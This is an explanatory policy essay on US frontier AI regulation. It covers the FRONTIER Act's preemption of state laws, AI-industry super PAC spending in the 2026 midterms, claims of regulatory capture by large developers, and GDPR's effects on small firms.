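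For three years, the June draft would have suspended state laws "specifically regulating the development" of models, while leaving laws on their use in place, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The suspension would have covered California's rule that developers publish summaries of their training data, for example. The preemption clause in the FRONTIER Act as introduced covers fewer subjects but has no end date. A summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan says the clause is aimed at the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois.

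One argument for a single national rule is that AI products cross state lines, as would a catastrophe. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that even Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill and opposes broad preemption, thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks. At the same debate, CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, said inconsistent rules are especially costly for small businesses and could drive some services out of a state. His example was laws that require websites to check users' ages while restricting the data they could use to do so.

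CCIA estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, so the estimate depends heavily on CCIA's assumption that state laws slow adoption a lot.

The argument about inconsistent rules is weaker for frontier safety, because the three state laws are similar and mostly bind the largest companies.

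Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) told Roll Call that the June draft would turn a minimum standard into a "federal ceiling". The state laws are the only binding American rules written specifically for frontier safety, so suspending them before a replacement works would leave a gap. In ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Carson objects that the July bill would displace state laws immediately, while the market for licensed verifiers would take years to set up. The gap may be smaller than he implies, because the bill's yearly compliance audits don't need a licensed verifier. Congress could avoid the gap by keeping each state duty in force until the matching federal duty begins.

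Trahan's revision would leave in place state laws that are more protective. Companies would get much less of the uniformity they want, and courts would have to decide which laws qualify. Obernolte hasn't agreed to the revision, and Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without him.

### Money in the 2026 elections

Two networks of campaign groups fought over AI regulation in the midterms. Leading the Future wants light federal rules, and its backers include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stricter rules, but it also has industry money, from Anthropic and Amodei. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives these results from a few days after the vote:

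| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41, with two races still undecided | 10 |

Leading the Future backed 48 candidates and 85% of them won, compared with 59% for Public First, but many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats. If 30 of them were certain to win anyway, 11 of the other 18 won, or 61%. Neither the 85% nor the 61% measures how many results the group's money changed.

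The networks spent most heavily against each other in a Democratic primary in New York. Alex Bores, who wrote the state's RAISE Act, lost after Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), summarising an analysis by The Intercept, puts the total slightly lower, at $21.3 million. A loss like this could discourage other legislators from writing AI laws, but it also mobilised safety advocates. OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million.

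Only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending went to contested general-election races, according to Bot Mutiny. One exception was South Carolina, where two pro-industry groups spent $4.8 million backing a Republican Senate candidate who lost, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

Winning candidates don't always do what their backers want. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, Florida's governor-elect, who then supported state AI rules that its funders oppose. Public First, which Anthropic helps to fund, helped elect Scott Wiener, whose AI safety law the company had supported. Wiener was writing AI safety bills well before this election, so the money probably didn't create his views, but it helped put an ally of Anthropic in Congress.

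Opponents of regulation also need to win over fewer lawmakers than its supporters do. Most bills need 60 Senate votes and then President Trump's signature, and Democrats will have 56 seats. A group that keeps enough Republican senators opposed can block a law even if most voters want it.

### Do large developers want regulation to protect themselves?

Cheaper rivals give the leading developers a commercial reason to ask for rules. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a Mozilla estimate that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were just over four months behind the best closed American ones in September. Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, finds the timing of companies' current calls for a slower pace "very suspicious". Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute warns against letting the companies form a "safety cartel".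 Both believe the companies' safety concerns are also genuine.

A company's position is better evidence of its motives when it would cost the company something:

| Position | Likely commercial effect |
|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic warn officials about Chinese open-weight models | Helps them against cheaper rivals |
| OpenAI reportedly supports tighter limits on China's access to AI chips | Slows down Chinese rivals |
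| OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024 | Avoided costs that most start-ups would not have had |
| Anthropic supported SB 53 | Accepted duties from which smaller rivals are mostly exempt |
| Anthropic supports a government power to block unsafe releases | Could delay its own best products |

The accusation that large developers want regulation to shut out rivals fits the first two positions well, but it doesn't fit OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 well, because a company that saw regulation as protection should have welcomed a law that covered only very expensive models. OpenAI has since changed its mind, possibly because of new dangers, new competition or both. Anthropic gave up little by supporting SB 53, because it already did most of what the law requires.

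A general slowdown wouldn't necessarily protect leading AI developers. If American developers paused for two months and open-weight developers didn't, a four-month lead would shrink to two. The leaders gain only if the rule also binds their rivals or restricts the release of open weights. Such proposals need the closest scrutiny, though they could still be justified, because users can remove the refusals from a model they download.

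### What European privacy law did to small companies

A fixed cost is easier for a large company to bear. If complying with a law costs $5 million a year, that is 0.025% of annual revenue for a developer with $20 billion in revenue and 10% for one with $50 million.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since May 2018, covers companies of almost every size. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store and found that about a third left the market after the law took effect, while the number of new apps fell by half. Many of the apps that left had few users, which limited the loss to consumers. But the researchers argue that the fall in new apps did serious harm, because nobody can tell in advance which ones will succeed.

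*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) studied the outside technology companies that websites use for services such as advertising. Websites cut their use of these suppliers by about 15% in the short run. The market became 17% more concentrated, and Google gained share relative to its rivals. By the end of 2018, websites were using as many suppliers as before, possibly because enforcement seemed weak.

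Chen, Frey and Presidente (2022) compared companies across many countries and estimated that the law cut the profits of exposed companies by about 8%, with small technology firms losing much more and large ones barely affected. None of these studies measured the benefits of better privacy, so they can't show that the law was a mistake.

The results are a good reason to exempt small companies from frontier AI laws, as SB 53 mostly does. They are weaker evidence of how those laws will affect the few companies that remain covered, because those companies can all afford compliance staff.

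### Rules that are harder to capture

Exempting small developers is risky because one of them could train a dangerous model. SB 53's basic duties for smaller frontier developers only partly address this risk. Legislators could add heavier duties that apply to a small company only if tests show that its model is dangerous.

According to Trahan's summary, the FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending that determine which companies are covered. The summary mentions no power to lower them. If there is none, lobbying over the thresholds could only reduce the number of companies covered. As training becomes more efficient, a dangerous model may need less computing power, so the Under Secretary should be able to raise or lower the computing threshold, and should have to publish the reasons for any change.

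Regulatory capture is harder when several offices can enforce a law. The FRONTIER Act would let both the federal government and state attorneys general seek penalties, so a company that persuaded one office to ignore a violation could still face a case from another.

Governments can also reduce their dependence on companies' expertise by hiring their own engineers and paying for independent research. SB 53 includes a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would let academics study AI on a larger scale if the legislature funds the cluster. Waiting periods, like those proposed for auditors, could also apply to officials who want to join a company they regulated.

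The public should be able to see who asks for changes to a bill. California published the arguments for and against SB 53, but not who asked legislators to remove audits from it. A legislature could require sponsors to publish any wording they receive from companies or campaigners, and to list their meetings with them. It could also pay someone to argue for the public. In Texas, a separate state office represents consumers when insurance companies ask the regulator for higher rates.
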